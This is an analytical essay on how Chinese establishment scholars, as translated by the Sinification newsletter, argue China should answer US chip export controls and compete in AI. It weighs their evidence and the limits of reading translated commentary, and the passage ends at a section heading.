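# Chinese thinkers on US-China technology competition and AI in Sinification's translations

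## What Sinification translates, and how to read it

Sinification is an English-language newsletter that translates and summarises what scholars in China's establishment write for Chinese readers. It covers foreign policy, the economy and society, and often the technology rivalry with the United States: American limits on chip sales to China, Chinese attempts to do without foreign suppliers, and competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Newsletterly's *Thomas des Garets Geddes* reprints the editors' argument that China's political system is opaque and its officials are hard to engage, so outsiders need other ways to see where the country is going. The editors put their readership at over 10,000.

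Thomas des Garets Geddes founded and runs the newsletter. He is an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, and was previously an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Germany, according to his RUSI biography, *Thomas des Garets Geddes*. He studied Chinese at the School of Oriental and African Studies and then sociology at Oxford, with a focus on Chinese nationalism. Sinification became a registered charity on 29 July 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document SINIFICATION*, and its legal purpose is to advance public education about China. In November 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed about 240 issues and two analysts, Jacob Mardell and James Farquharson, alongside des Garets Geddes.

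Sinification translates people it calls "establishment intellectuals". The historian David Ownby, who studies the same group, describes them in Kalavinka Advisors' *Intellectuals, Secret Societies and China Observations* as neither propagandists nor dissenters. They write mostly in China, hope to sway the public, and take up current questions "to the extent they can". That qualification matters a good deal when judging how much weight to give their articles.

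Since January 2026 Sinification has also produced a monthly digest with Sinocism, Bill Bishop's China newsletter. Bishop announced the arrangement in Sinocism's *China's Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026). Each digest summarises articles in one paragraph apiece and gives the writer's position, the outlet and the date. The summaries are written in the writer's voice, though most of the wording is the editors'. For the July issue, Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), the editors disclosed that they chose the articles and the points to stress, used AI to help draft the summaries, and then revised them. The digests are therefore a good guide to a writer's argument but not to their exact wording.

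### The controls and the vocabulary

The export controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 are the background to nearly all the technology pieces. They restrict the sale to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them, and related technology. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the stated purpose was to stop China from building a chip industry able to compete at the most advanced "nodes", the newest generations of manufacturing process. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and gets more calculation out of the same electricity. Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times across thousands of chips at once, so a developer with only older chips needs more of them, more power and more time. The controls did not target legacy chips,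 the older kind that go into cars and appliances.

Washington has since widened the rules. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai traces their spread from chips to equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps AI processors supplied with data. It concludes that the controls now target the whole process that produces China's most advanced AI, rather than individual products.

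Three Chinese terms recur in the replies. A *chokehold* (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") is a foreign power's ability to cut off a technology that China cannot yet make; some translators prefer "chokepoint". *Self-reliance* is the aim of making critical technologies at home, so that no foreign government can withhold them. The *national mobilisation system* (举国体制) is the state's practice of concentrating public resources on a chosen technological goal. Writers now often add "new-model" to this term, which refers to a real choice about where public money and talent go, though it can sound like a slogan.

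### One edition, part by part

Di Dongsheng, a scholar of international political economy at Renmin University in Beijing, published an essay on AI competition in September 2025. Sinification published its translation, *China's AI Strategy*, that autumn in its usual format.

The post opens with an introduction by an outsider, Rebecca Arcesati, a lead analyst at MERICS and a former colleague of des Garets Geddes. She puts the essay in context and objects that Di worries mostly about an American AI bubble, though China may have one of its own. Ten key points follow, in the editors' words, and then a quotation chosen for its force. A profile of Di gives his year of birth, posts, research interests, contacts with ministries, and visiting positions in Paris, Durham, Brussels and Washington. The essay comes after all of this, under its original title, with the names of the outlet and the translator,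 Paddy Stephens.

Some square brackets in the translations give the original Chinese for a phrase that is hard to translate, and these are worth looking up in a dictionary even for readers who know no Chinese. For example, the translation of Di has the American technology sector taking a dose of "copium", but the Chinese in brackets is the ordinary word for a placebo, and the translator chose the internet slang. Other brackets explain an allusion to Mao or to a science-fiction novel. In one, the editors warn that they could find no public source for a remark Di attributes to an unnamed "American strategist". The editors' insertions can also contain errors. One puts the White House's AI Action Plan two weeks before Shanghai's AI conference of July 2025, when the gap was three days.

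Sinification's English titles need the same care, because they can differ from the originals. Di called his essay "Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The English headline, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", comes from a comparison with Mao's civil-war strategy that he introduces with "if I understand correctly". The difference is greater for *Why China Is Winning the Chip War* (2025), by He Pengyu, a researcher at Peking University. In his own title, he warns the Chinese chip industry against "self-sabotage", and he treats catching up as something that will happen in time but hasn't happened yet.

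Not every edition has a translator like Stephens. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (2025), by the innovation scholar Huang Ping, is labelled a "lightly edited machine translation", so an argument that depends on a single adjective in it is unreliable. The edition on Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, reprints an interview he gave in English. It needed no translation, but he was speaking to foreigners and may write differently for a domestic audience.

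### The writers and their outlets

The table gives each writer's post at the time of the text, except for Zheng, whose post is that of July 2026.

| Writer | Post | Where the text appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Yang | Director, National School of Development, Peking University | Interview with Guancha, around New Year 2023 | The technology rivalry and China's economy |
| Lu Feng | Professor, School of Government, Peking University | Interview with Guancha, January 2023 | Answering the chip controls |
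| He Pengyu | Postdoctoral researcher, School of Government, Peking University | *Beijing Cultural Review*, January 2025 | Strategy for the chip industry |
| Di Dongsheng | Professor and deputy dean, School of International Studies, Renmin University | *Overseas Monthly Report*, September 2025 | US-China competition in AI |
| Huang Ping | Associate professor, Chinese University of Hong Kong | *Greater Bay Area Review*, 16 September 2025 | China's choice of path in AI |
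| Liu Shaoshan | Researcher in embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) | Sinification's translation, which the newsletter ChinaTalk also ran | Taking Chinese AI abroad |
| Zheng Yongnian | Dean, School of Public Policy, Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen | English-language interview | The technology rivalry |

Yao gave his interview around New Year 2023, some three months after the controls. Sinification's *PKU Economist Yao Yang on US-China Tech War and China's Economy* places the interview "a couple of weeks" before the edition. Sinification's *Sitemap* lists that edition as the second of 2023, three before Lu's. Lu's edition, *US-China Chip War*, opens with a greeting for the Year of the Rabbit, which began on 22 January, and a financial news site quoted it on 2 February, so Yao's edition belongs to January. Yao has since moved to Shanghai University of Finance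 and Economics, where Pekingnology's *Yao Yang calls for homegrown confidence and openness* places him from May 2025.

Two Peking University professors are both called Lu Feng in the Latin alphabet, as China Policy's *chips answer US block on supply with PRC block on demand* warns. The one who writes on chips is 路风, a political economist and long-standing advocate of homegrown technology. The other, 卢峰, is an economist. The "Lu Feng" who calls for public investment to shift towards consumption in the January 2026 digest is almost certainly 卢峰. In Sinification's *Industrial Maximalism*, 路风 blames liberal economists for policies that held back Chinese industry.

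None of the four outlets is an official channel for announcing government decisions. Guancha is a nationalist-leaning news and commentary website in Shanghai with a large general readership. *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横) is a journal of ideas that runs long essays for educated readers. *Greater Bay Area Review* (大湾区评论), named after the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangzhou, publishes policy commentary. Zheng writes for it regularly, and the February and July 2026 digests draw on three of his pieces there. The *Overseas Monthly Report* (域外月报) is a periodical of Renmin University, where Di works.

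### What such a text is evidence of

A translated article shows only that a person with a known post made a certain argument and that an outlet in China was able to publish it. According to Sinification's summary, Yao, a leading economist, argued on Guancha that overly strong calls within China for technological autonomy had made American decoupling worse. Whether or not he is right, the article's publication is evidence that Chinese discussion of self-reliance allows more than one view.

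These essays don't reliably show what the government intends, because their authors mostly make recommendations. When Di writes that China "should employ all available tools" to spread its AI, he seems to think the state is not yet doing so, or not doing enough. But scholars also write in support of what officials have already decided. The wording alone doesn't show which he is doing, so a reader needs to compare the essay with a plan, a regulation or a budget.

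An author's access to officials doesn't show that he influences policy, either. According to his profile, Di has frequent exchanges with officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning body), the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's International Liaison Department. That is a reason to read him, but it doesn't show whether he advises these officials or listens to them, on which subjects, or whether anyone has acted on what he said. Yao told The Wire China that top academics in China are closer to government than their American counterparts. If so, access like Di's is less distinctive. People with access also disagree with one another, so Beijing can hardly be following all of them. In Sinocism's January digest, Di traces deflation mainly to a shortage of liquidity and wants the central bank freer to buy government bonds,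 while several economists who have advised the government want state investment moved from manufacturing to consumption.

It is harder still to judge how common a view is, because the editors look for what is unusual. In July 2026 there was plenty of Chinese commentary on a new international AI organisation and on a Chinese model said to rival American ones. The editors found much of it "boilerplate" and, as Sinocism records, instead ran two pieces that resisted triumphalism, one of them by Huang Ping. That choice makes sense for readers with limited time, but someone who counted opinions in that month's AI section would find only caution, when by the editors' own account the ordinary commentary was different. The Washington think tank CSIS runs its own translation library, and its published criteria include how widely cited a document is and whether it represents the official line. Readers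 can usefully ask the same questions about a Sinification edition, though the answers would not amount to a survey.

The writers in the table are also not fully independent of one another. Three were at Peking University when they wrote, two of them in the same school. The table doesn't include everyone Sinification has published on the subject. *New Fudan Report US China Chip War*, by Shen and Mo, adds a view from Shanghai.

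Censorship affects Chinese writing before any editor abroad sees it, so it is hard to know why a writer leaves something out. Arcesati remarks that Di seems less preoccupied with Xi Jinping's faith in AI as a cure for China's problems than with American dreams of superintelligence. Di may share that faith, find it uninteresting, or think it unwise to discuss, and the essay doesn't show which. So if an argument doesn't appear in these translations, that is weak evidence that nobody in China holds it.

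The paywall also hides much of the argument from non-subscribers. Paying subscribers get the full archive, but the free part of Yao's edition stops in the middle of his fourth key point, on subsidies for the chip industry, and Lu's stops before the interview begins. As a result, the opening quotation is the part that circulates. investingLive's *China academic says US chip war on China a 'nuclear weapon'* (2023) gave financial traders Lu's most combative lines, in which he calls China's market its "nuclear weapon", with almost none of the reasoning behind them. Lu's *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, which CSIS translated and made free to read alongside the Chinese, gives a fuller version of his thinking. It treats the market as a source of leverage within a larger case for building a complete chip supply chain in China.

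## How China should answer US chip controls

Lu Feng, Yao Yang and He Pengyu all think that the export controls hurt China and that China can make its own legacy chips. They disagree about how to use that ability. Lu wants to punish foreign companies that obey Washington. Yao would rather calm the dispute through trade, while He Pengyu wants Chinese firms to take over the market for legacy chips and then move on to more advanced ones.

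### Lu Feng: shut out the companies that comply

According to industry figures Lu cites, American companies held 46.3% of the world semiconductor market in 2021, and buyers in China accounted for 34.6% of sales, or $192.5 billion. He therefore calls American technology and the Chinese market two "nuclear weapons". Lu argues that Washington can't cut China off completely, because American chip companies would lose so much revenue that they would have to cut investment and lay off staff. So it blocks a few critical technologies and lets its firms keep selling everything else. Lu wants China to end that arrangement by having its government review the Chinese sales of any foreign company that enforces the controls.

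His main example is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML earned most of its revenue from older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, not the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the newest chips require. If ASML withheld the new machines, China could ban the old ones, which would cost ASML more and leave room for Chinese competitors. In the Guancha interview, which the Substack account csloh reposted in translation, Lu proposes that China treat Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, the same way and refuse its other chips if it stops selling China its best ones.

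The other half of Lu's plan is to make chips without foreign equipment. Lu observes that China has companies at almost every stage of chipmaking, but that they have mostly traded with foreigners rather than with one another. AMEC, a Shanghai firm, built China's first chip-etching machines, but mainland chipmakers did not buy them, and its first real customers were Taiwanese. Lu wants the state to sponsor production lines without American equipment, and then lines without any foreign equipment. These would start at the 28-nanometre (nm) node and move on to the newer 14nm process. A body answering directly to the Party leadership would coordinate the work, as one did for the atomic bomb, but companies would carry it out and their products would have to sell.

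Lu's plan assumes that China can refuse foreign goods without hurting itself too much, and this assumption is weak. Lu admits that Chinese equipment and materials are not yet good enough, and a chipmaker that can't buy ASML's older machines will struggle to build the 28 nm lines his plan depends on. Voice of America's *出于对美国芯片限制的愤怒 中国领导人试图报复* (2023), relaying an Associated Press report, gives a similar reason for Beijing's slowness to retaliate. Chinese factories assemble most of the world's smartphones and tablets, and they import more than $300 billion of foreign chips a year to do so. Lu also exaggerates how much American chip companies depend on China. He writes that Qualcomm and Nvidia get more than 70% of their revenue there, but Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2022 gives about 26%, including Hong Kong.

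Beijing eventually tried something like this in May 2023, when it barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from China's critical information infrastructure. *China's response to the US tech war*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, describes the ban as a first direct retaliation. Micron was a cautious choice, since buyers can also get memory chips from South Korean and Chinese makers. The ban didn't deter Washington, which widened the controls again at the end of 2024.

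### Yao Yang: trade more, and keep a card in reserve

Yao thought that loud Chinese calls for autonomy had made the decoupling worse, and he proposed a gentler response. In Sinification's summary, he argues that China can make low-end and mid-range chips by itself and should counter Washington with freer trade and closer ties to Japan and Europe. If the US tightened the embargo further, China could ban exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

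Yao explains his economic reasoning more clearly in an interview that April, *Yao Yang on Why China and the U.S. Need to Talk* (Davis, 2023). When the United States cuts off chips, he argues, China has to build capacity that an integrated world economy would not need, while Washington pays companies to build factories at home. He calls this "a total waste on both sides" and wants the two governments to negotiate rules for competition. By December he was applying the point to legacy chips in *Beijing Daily*. *I Have Always Had Strong Confidence in the Chinese Economy* argues that the United States already led in these chips, so China could have put its effort into other industries if the restrictions had not forced it to make them. Yao thus emphasizes the cost that the restrictions impose on China rather than the missing industrial base that concerns Lu. According to Sinification's *PKU Prof.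 Yao Yang on Sino-US Relations*, he also held that two parallel technology systems could not emerge.

Yao's view that Chinese rhetoric made things worse has some support. DIIS notes that some analysts trace the whole technology war to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to upgrade its manufacturing. The opposite view is common in China. Pan Jiaofeng, who heads a policy institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China Daily (2026) that others were imposing decoupling on the country. An ambitious industrial plan may well have alarmed Washington, but it is much harder to show that quieter commentary would have brought milder controls in 2022, because Washington wanted to hold back Chinese capability, however modestly anyone described it.

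Yao's remedy ran into trouble almost at once. On 26 January 2023, Bloomberg reported that Japan and the Netherlands were about to join the American controls (Zhang and Welch 2023, *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*). Both governments announced their own controls in March, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. But a few weeks is too short to test a trade policy, and Yao may have a better case over a longer period. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares today's controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The allies quarrelled over enforcement even then, and they now have more to lose from restricting trade with China than the United States does.

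Rare-earth restrictions, which Yao had seen as a reserve option, proved to be Beijing's most effective move. In a September 2025 lecture, which Farquharson introduces in *Yao Yang on China’s Leverage in the US Trade War (Part 3)*, Yao credited them with forcing the Americans to negotiate over tariffs. He was furious with those who had wanted China to endure more pain than the United States, and reckoned that China would have lost about ten million jobs if it had done nothing. He expected China to settle on export licences for rare earths, and thought Washington might relax its chip controls in return.

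By then Yao was also recommending a chokehold, using rare earths. China can withhold these without stopping its own factories, whereas Lu's proposal to refuse foreign chips and tools would hurt many of them. The Asia Society concludes that Beijing's mineral licensing has turned export controls into a two-way contest.

### He Pengyu: start with the chips nobody envies

He Pengyu, a former student of Lu's, published his essay two years into the controls. It offers more description than advice, and focuses on the rapid growth of China's legacy chip production, which he thinks both Chinese and American observers have underestimated.

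He begins by saying that a chip's quality depends on its design, packaging and materials as well as its manufacturing process, so a company with a mature process can still improve its product. Electric cars, for instance, have created demand for silicon carbide chips, for which a newer manufacturing process is not the main concern.

He also writes that cars, consumer electronics and machinery take about 70% of the world's chip output, and that large, steady orders give a manufacturer repeated chances to find faults and cut costs. Prices are low, so only an efficient producer makes money. The leading companies are organised around customers who pay for performance, and they tend to notice late when the cheaper market changes. A newcomer is unlikely to displace them in advanced chips, but it can learn in the cheaper market, which they neglect.

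The 70% figure describes how many chips industry uses, not how much they are worth. According to Lu's figures, processes below 10 nm made up only 2% of world capacity in 2021, yet advanced chips brought in half the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking. AI chips belong to that small and very profitable part of the market.

He Pengyu attributes Washington's decision to leave legacy chips alone to supply and demand around 2020. Companies based in mainland China made only 5% of the world's chips, and American, European and Japanese firms controlled nearly all the equipment and materials, so the Chinese legacy industry seemed harmless. China was also the largest chip market, and American companies wanted to keep selling there. TSMC, Samsung and Taiwan's UMC were then planning more mature-process capacity in China. If they had filled the market, he thinks, Chinese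 suppliers would have had no customers to learn from and the United States would probably have won.

The pandemic and the boom in electric cars upset this. The worldwide chip shortage of 2020 and 2021 was worst for legacy chips, and Chinese firms expanded in response. They kept expanding after the shortage became a glut in late 2022; by his figures, Chinese capacity grew 12% in 2023, more than twice the world rate. The new factories also helped Chinese toolmakers, because a new line can start with Chinese equipment, while replacing a foreign machine on a working line is risky and requires customers to recertify the chips. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, grew about 50% a year from 2020. The expansion in legacy chips thus helped create the domestic supply chain that Lu had wanted the state to organise.

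### The Japanese precedent

He Pengyu cites Japan as evidence that a country can start with cheap chips and rise to the top of the industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese calculator companies imported most of their chips from the United States. American manufacturers cared more about mainframe computers, and the calculator chips they delivered varied in quality. The Japanese companies therefore turned to domestic chipmakers and constantly pressed them for lower prices and faster deliveries.

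Under this pressure, the chipmakers learned to raise their yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. For example, if a wafer costs $1,000 to process and holds 200 chips, raising the yield from 50% to 80% cuts the cost of a working chip from $10 to $6.25.

Calculators also led Japanese firms to CMOS circuits, while most American firms used NMOS for their early memory chips. An NMOS circuit can draw current even when idle, whereas CMOS pairs two opposite types of transistor so that current flows mainly when the circuit switches. CMOS was riskier to develop, but low power consumption was very important in a portable device, and calculator sales were big enough to justify the risk. Japanese firms gradually made CMOS cheaper than NMOS and acquired most of the expertise.

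Japanese firms then moved into memory chips for computers. As engineers packed more transistors onto each chip, CMOS's lower power consumption became a bigger advantage. When demand jumped in 1983 and 1984, the Japanese firms could expand quickly because they had higher yields and automated plants, and American firms lost share. By 1986 Japan dominated the world memory market and nearly all the American companies had left it.

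He Pengyu gives two reasons for the decline of Japan's chip industry in the 1990s. First, Japanese companies pursued technical excellence and missed the growing market for personal computer and mobile phone chips, which went to South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. Second, Tokyo gave in to Washington by signing two semiconductor agreements that reserved at least 20% of the Japanese market for foreign chips and stopped Japanese firms from competing on price. He connects the two by arguing that a country that gives up its mass market retreats into niches. That's plausible, but the essay doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agreements and how much from bad commercial judgement. If bad judgement was the main cause, Japan's experience is weak evidence against compromise.

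### Does legacy strength carry over to AI chips?

An important difference between Japan and China is that Japan was among the countries imposing technology controls, not their target. *Hard Then, Harder Now* records that it was a member of CoCom. Japanese chipmakers moved from calculators to memory using the same basic technology, and no foreign government tried to keep the necessary machines from them.

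Chinese chipmakers do face that obstacle. EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than DUV machines, so they can print finer patterns in one exposure. Without EUV, a factory has to build up the finest patterns through several DUV exposures, and each extra step can introduce defects. If a process needs 30 additional steps and 99% of the chips survive each one, only about 74% survive them all. A manufacturer that has learned to control defects on legacy chips will lose fewer, but that skill can't fully make up for the lack of EUV. CSIS puts the near-term limit of Chinese production at about 7 nm, well behind the processes used to make the best AI chips.

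Packaging is another route, and it fits He Pengyu's argument that manufacturing is only one part of a chip. A designer can combine several less advanced chips in one package to get more computing power. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, made this case in June 2025 and named packaging and open-source design as ways around the restrictions. However, older chips use more power, and the controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need.

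The most promising link is probably through the toolmakers, because legacy factories give them revenue and practice that help them build better machines. CSIS says Chinese firms now supply about 40% of the domestic market in etching and thin-film deposition, though it suspects that much of the recent growth in equipment sales comes from mature processes. The gap is in lithography, where a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If the machine works in mass production, it will remove the main objection to He Pengyu's forecast. But that success would come more from reverse engineering than from the calculator route, and would look more like the national mobilisation system that Lu admires.

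On this evidence, legacy chip production makes China better at using the machines it has and helps it build some of those it lacks. He Pengyu is right that these gains are valuable, but they do not mean that catching up in AI chips is "only a matter of time", at least within a period short enough to matter for the present competition.

### Overcapacity and countermeasures

Critics inside China object that this expansion is *involution* (内卷), a race in which companies cut prices until nobody gains. They have some support from CSIS, which reports that Chinese capacity in mature chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. He Pengyu replies by citing company results for the third quarter of 2024, when SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used more than 90% of its capacity and Hua Hong used 105.3%. He says that any excess capacity is in older and less efficient plants,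 and that competition should decide which of them survive.

Busy factories show that customers want the chips, but not that the chips sell for enough to cover the cost of building the factories without state help. The US Commerce Department put Chinese subsidies to the industry at about $150 billion over a decade, Deutsche Welle (2023) reported. SMIC's profits don't settle the question either. He Pengyu says that its revenue doubled from 2020 and its net profit rose 56%, but doesn't make clear whether the profit figure is also measured from 2020. If it is, profit grew much more slowly than sales, as one would expect in a price war.

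He argues that China should set no limit on its expansion in legacy chips and should openly aim to dominate the market. He also wants China to take reciprocal measures at home against American companies that support the restrictions, so that they can't squeeze out Chinese firms. Elsewhere in the essay he goes further and suggests that China could impose its own chokehold on legacy chips. Lu had the same idea, describing it as blocking 80% of the market in reply to a blockade of 20%.

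He Pengyu justifies this last proposal as reciprocity, saying that the United States has effectively barred Chinese chips from its market. But China can't withhold chips from companies that aren't buying them. It would have to restrict chips inside other goods or act on companies in third countries, and buyers might respond by finding other suppliers. Deutsche Welle reported that in December 2023, before he wrote, the Commerce Department announced a survey of where American companies get their legacy chips, so Washington was already paying attention to the dependence on Chinese chips that his proposal relies on.

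### Has the contest reached a stalemate?

Di thinks China has already survived the worst. He writes that badly designed sanctions created an entire alternative supply chain inside China. In his view, the American offensive in chips has now reached a stalemate, and China will probably begin a counterattack within five years. The sequence of retreat, stalemate and counterattack comes from Mao's theory of protracted war. Di doesn't say what a counterattack in chips would consist of, so it will be hard to judge whether his forecast, which runs to 2030, was right.

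His claim about the supply chain is better supported. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers had only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share then rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Fear of losing foreign products persuaded Chinese companies to buy inferior local ones, which subsidies had failed to do. This is very close to Lu's diagnosis. But the controls don't explain all of the growth. He Pengyu says the expansion began with the chip shortage of 2020–21, before the October 2022 rules. The state has also ordered purchases directly, reportedly telling telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localisation.

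The word "entire" is also too strong. Chinese-made chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against an official target of 70%. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese firms would supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026, but such a share can rise either because Chinese chips have improved or because American ones have disappeared.

Di's evidence for a stalemate is that China officially rejected the weakened chips Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Soon afterwards, on 8 December 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, which is two generations behind its newest design, in return for 25% of the revenue. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy* follows the dispute this caused in Washington and Beijing. The Trump administration argued that sales would earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. Its critics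 feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and companies. In January 2026 Washington approved sales with a cap and compulsory testing, but by February the State Department was holding up licences while it pressed for tighter rules.

Chinese commentators were also divided over whether to buy. Supporters said that a shortage of computing power was slowing Chinese AI. Opponents pointed out that Washington had stopped sales of Nvidia's earlier H20 chip without warning in April 2025. They feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and that developers who built on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, would find it hard to switch. Some also suspected hidden "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but considered making buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with each order. This is a milder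 form of Lu's control over demand, in which China uses access to its market to find customers for its own suppliers but still lets in the American chips it needs. Yao had predicted some relaxation of the controls as part of a bargain over rare earths, and the timing fits that prediction, although the administration gave other reasons.

The episode is evidence against the stalemate Di describes. China could turn down a poor chip, but it let some companies buy a good one. Those companies had not yet placed orders when Wang and Delach wrote, so the approvals show how much Beijing was willing to allow but not how many chips the companies bought.

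## Whether China's strength in applying AI can make up for weaker invention

If Chinese developers stay short of advanced chips for some years, China needs another way to keep up in AI. Huang Ping and Di Dongsheng both recommend applying AI across Chinese industry, faster and more cheaply than anyone else, while the Americans pursue the most powerful general models. Their arguments for this differ, and Huang has since revised part of his view.

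### Why AI counts as national power

Huang sets AI apart from high-speed rail, 5G and nuclear power, which he thinks mainly reflect a country's industrial ability. He calls AI the "operating system" of future society because it could change how people produce things, who holds power and even how people think. Developing it takes research, capital, factories, customers and competent government, so he treats the AI race as a contest of overall national strength. The metaphor is hard to test, but the list of requirements is useful because China is strong in some and weak in others.

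In an April 2025 speech, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Moment*, Di argued that whoever holds the core of manufacturing stands at the centre of the world, and that the struggle for it is zero-sum. In his telling, Ming China gave up long-distance seafaring, and Europe took over the sea routes and then the production. The centre later moved to the United States, then to Japan and its neighbours, and after 1992 back to southeastern China. It might now move again. Some production has been leaving for Vietnam and India since 2012, though Di says the companies leaving are mostly foreign.

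Di hopes automation will keep manufacturers from moving abroad. If wages make up 30% of a product's cost, moving production to a country where wages are a fifth as high saves 24% of the cost. If automation has cut wages to 5% of the cost, the same move saves only 4%, and shipping parts to the new site could easily cancel that out. He points to "dark factories" in Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shenzhen and Dongguan, which run day and night with a handful of technicians.

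The same arithmetic removes China's wage advantage over richer countries, since a factory with hardly any workers could just as easily be in Ohio. Di needs another reason to build it in China, and Huang gives some that don't depend on low wages. A manufacturer in the Greater Bay Area can find materials, components, design and logistics within about 100 kilometres. The size of Chinese industry keeps costs down, and companies, universities and officials have spent decades learning to work together.

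Researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School see similar strengths in humanoid robots, where several Chinese makers have already produced more than 1,000 units. But the robots still need much better models of the physical world, which could take five to ten years. The researchers also think the industry could go through falling prices and overcapacity, as electric cars and solar panels did.

### Huang Ping's case for "not losing"

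Huang divides the rivalry into three stages. From 2012 to 2019, American companies laid the foundations of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on graphics chips. Chinese companies used American chips and free American software to build tools for jobs such as credit-risk control and shopping recommendations. From 2020 to 2023, the Americans kept their lead with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Nvidia held more than 80% of the market for high-end computing, while Chinese companies concentrated more on particular industries. Huang dates the third stage from 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 approached the best American models and cost much less to run. He argues that the two countries have since belonged to the same technological generation and that neither can soon overwhelm the other.

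That is more convincing for models than for chips. Huang writes that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed about 90% as well as Nvidia's A100 when running a trained model. But the A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia had released two newer generations by the time he wrote. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says practitioners still described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind.

Huang concedes that China is weak at going from 0 to 1, but thinks it is strong at going from 1 to 10, as it showed with high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars. His team spent two years visiting laboratories and companies in the Greater Bay Area and around Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Most people they met put Chinese industry at a medium level, as Zheng Yongnian does in his book *The Middle-Technology Trap*. Some Chinese commentators believe instead that the country has already reached the top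 of the scale.

Huang therefore sets a modest goal for China. Washington wants to win, but China would succeed by "not losing". In Huang's view, China should keep pace in the most urgent technologies and accept gaps elsewhere. This is sensible for a follower, which can skip the experiments that failed for the leader, but it works only as long as China stays close behind.

Huang wants the state to stop overinvesting in basic research, because applied projects labelled as basic research have been taking the money and producing little beyond papers. He would use the national mobilisation system to create demand instead. Hospitals, schools, transport authorities and state-owned energy companies would buy AI, even immature AI, giving private developers revenue and feedback while leaving the choice of technologies to the market. He also wants local governments to have more freedom to back local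 companies, as Shenzhen backed the carmaker BYD. He accepts that this invites corruption but considers idle officials a worse problem. He warns against technological nationalism because foreign buyers already distrust the "Chinese AI" label, and he wants China to open up to joint research and foreign partners even if other countries do not reciprocate.

The idea of the state as a customer resembles He Pengyu's account of Japanese calculator makers, whose constant demands improved Japan's chips. But those companies were competing to survive, whereas a state hospital that buys AI because it was told to may not complain when the AI works badly.

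Huang's advice on basic research has a larger weakness. He says that foreign governments block technologies, not science, and that nobody can seal off knowledge. But Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that companies and governments are unlikely to share disruptive breakthroughs as relations come to resemble a cold war, and that China could fall permanently behind.

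### Culture or institutions?

Huang uses the "Needham question" to explain the weakness at 0 to 1. Joseph Needham, a British biochemist and historian of China, asked why modern science arose in the West when Chinese civilisation had long been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Huang prefers the answer of Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University. Wu holds that China had an overwhelmingly strong tradition of learning for practical ends and lacked the ideal of knowledge for its own sake. Huang thinks this still affects Chinese researchers, who publish in the best journals but mostly look for useful knowledge. In Huang's view, original discoveries tend to come from curiosity with no practical aim.

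The introduction to Huang's essay mentions a rival answer by the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who blamed a formal and hierarchical civil service examination system for holding back potential innovators. If Wu is right, the weakness is very old and China may do best to work around it. If Lin is right, the weakness came from how the state selected and rewarded clever people, which a government can change.

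Institutions seem to me to explain the evidence from AI better than culture does. Asialink notes that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of leading American AI teams, while major international awards rarely go to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. So people from the same culture do original work when they have different employers and colleagues. This doesn't rule culture out, because emigrants are not a random sample and many also studied abroad. But Huang's own history also supports the institutional explanation. Two of the pioneers in his first stage, DeepMind and Nvidia, were companies, and Nvidia's practical interest in selling chips did not stop it from doing original work. Lin's explanation is incomplete too, because the imperial examinations ended in 1905 and something else must explain any weakness since then.

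In July 2026, Huang complained that China's best AI researchers were stuck in state universities and institutes whose bureaucratic metrics stifle creativity (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*). This diagnosis is much closer to Lin's than to Wu's. Huang still trusted private companies, and he wanted the leading technology companies to take over foundational research and the training of talent. But he now called the rivalry a "knockout game" that threatened China's technological sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence in a long stalemate.

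### Di Dongsheng's two paths

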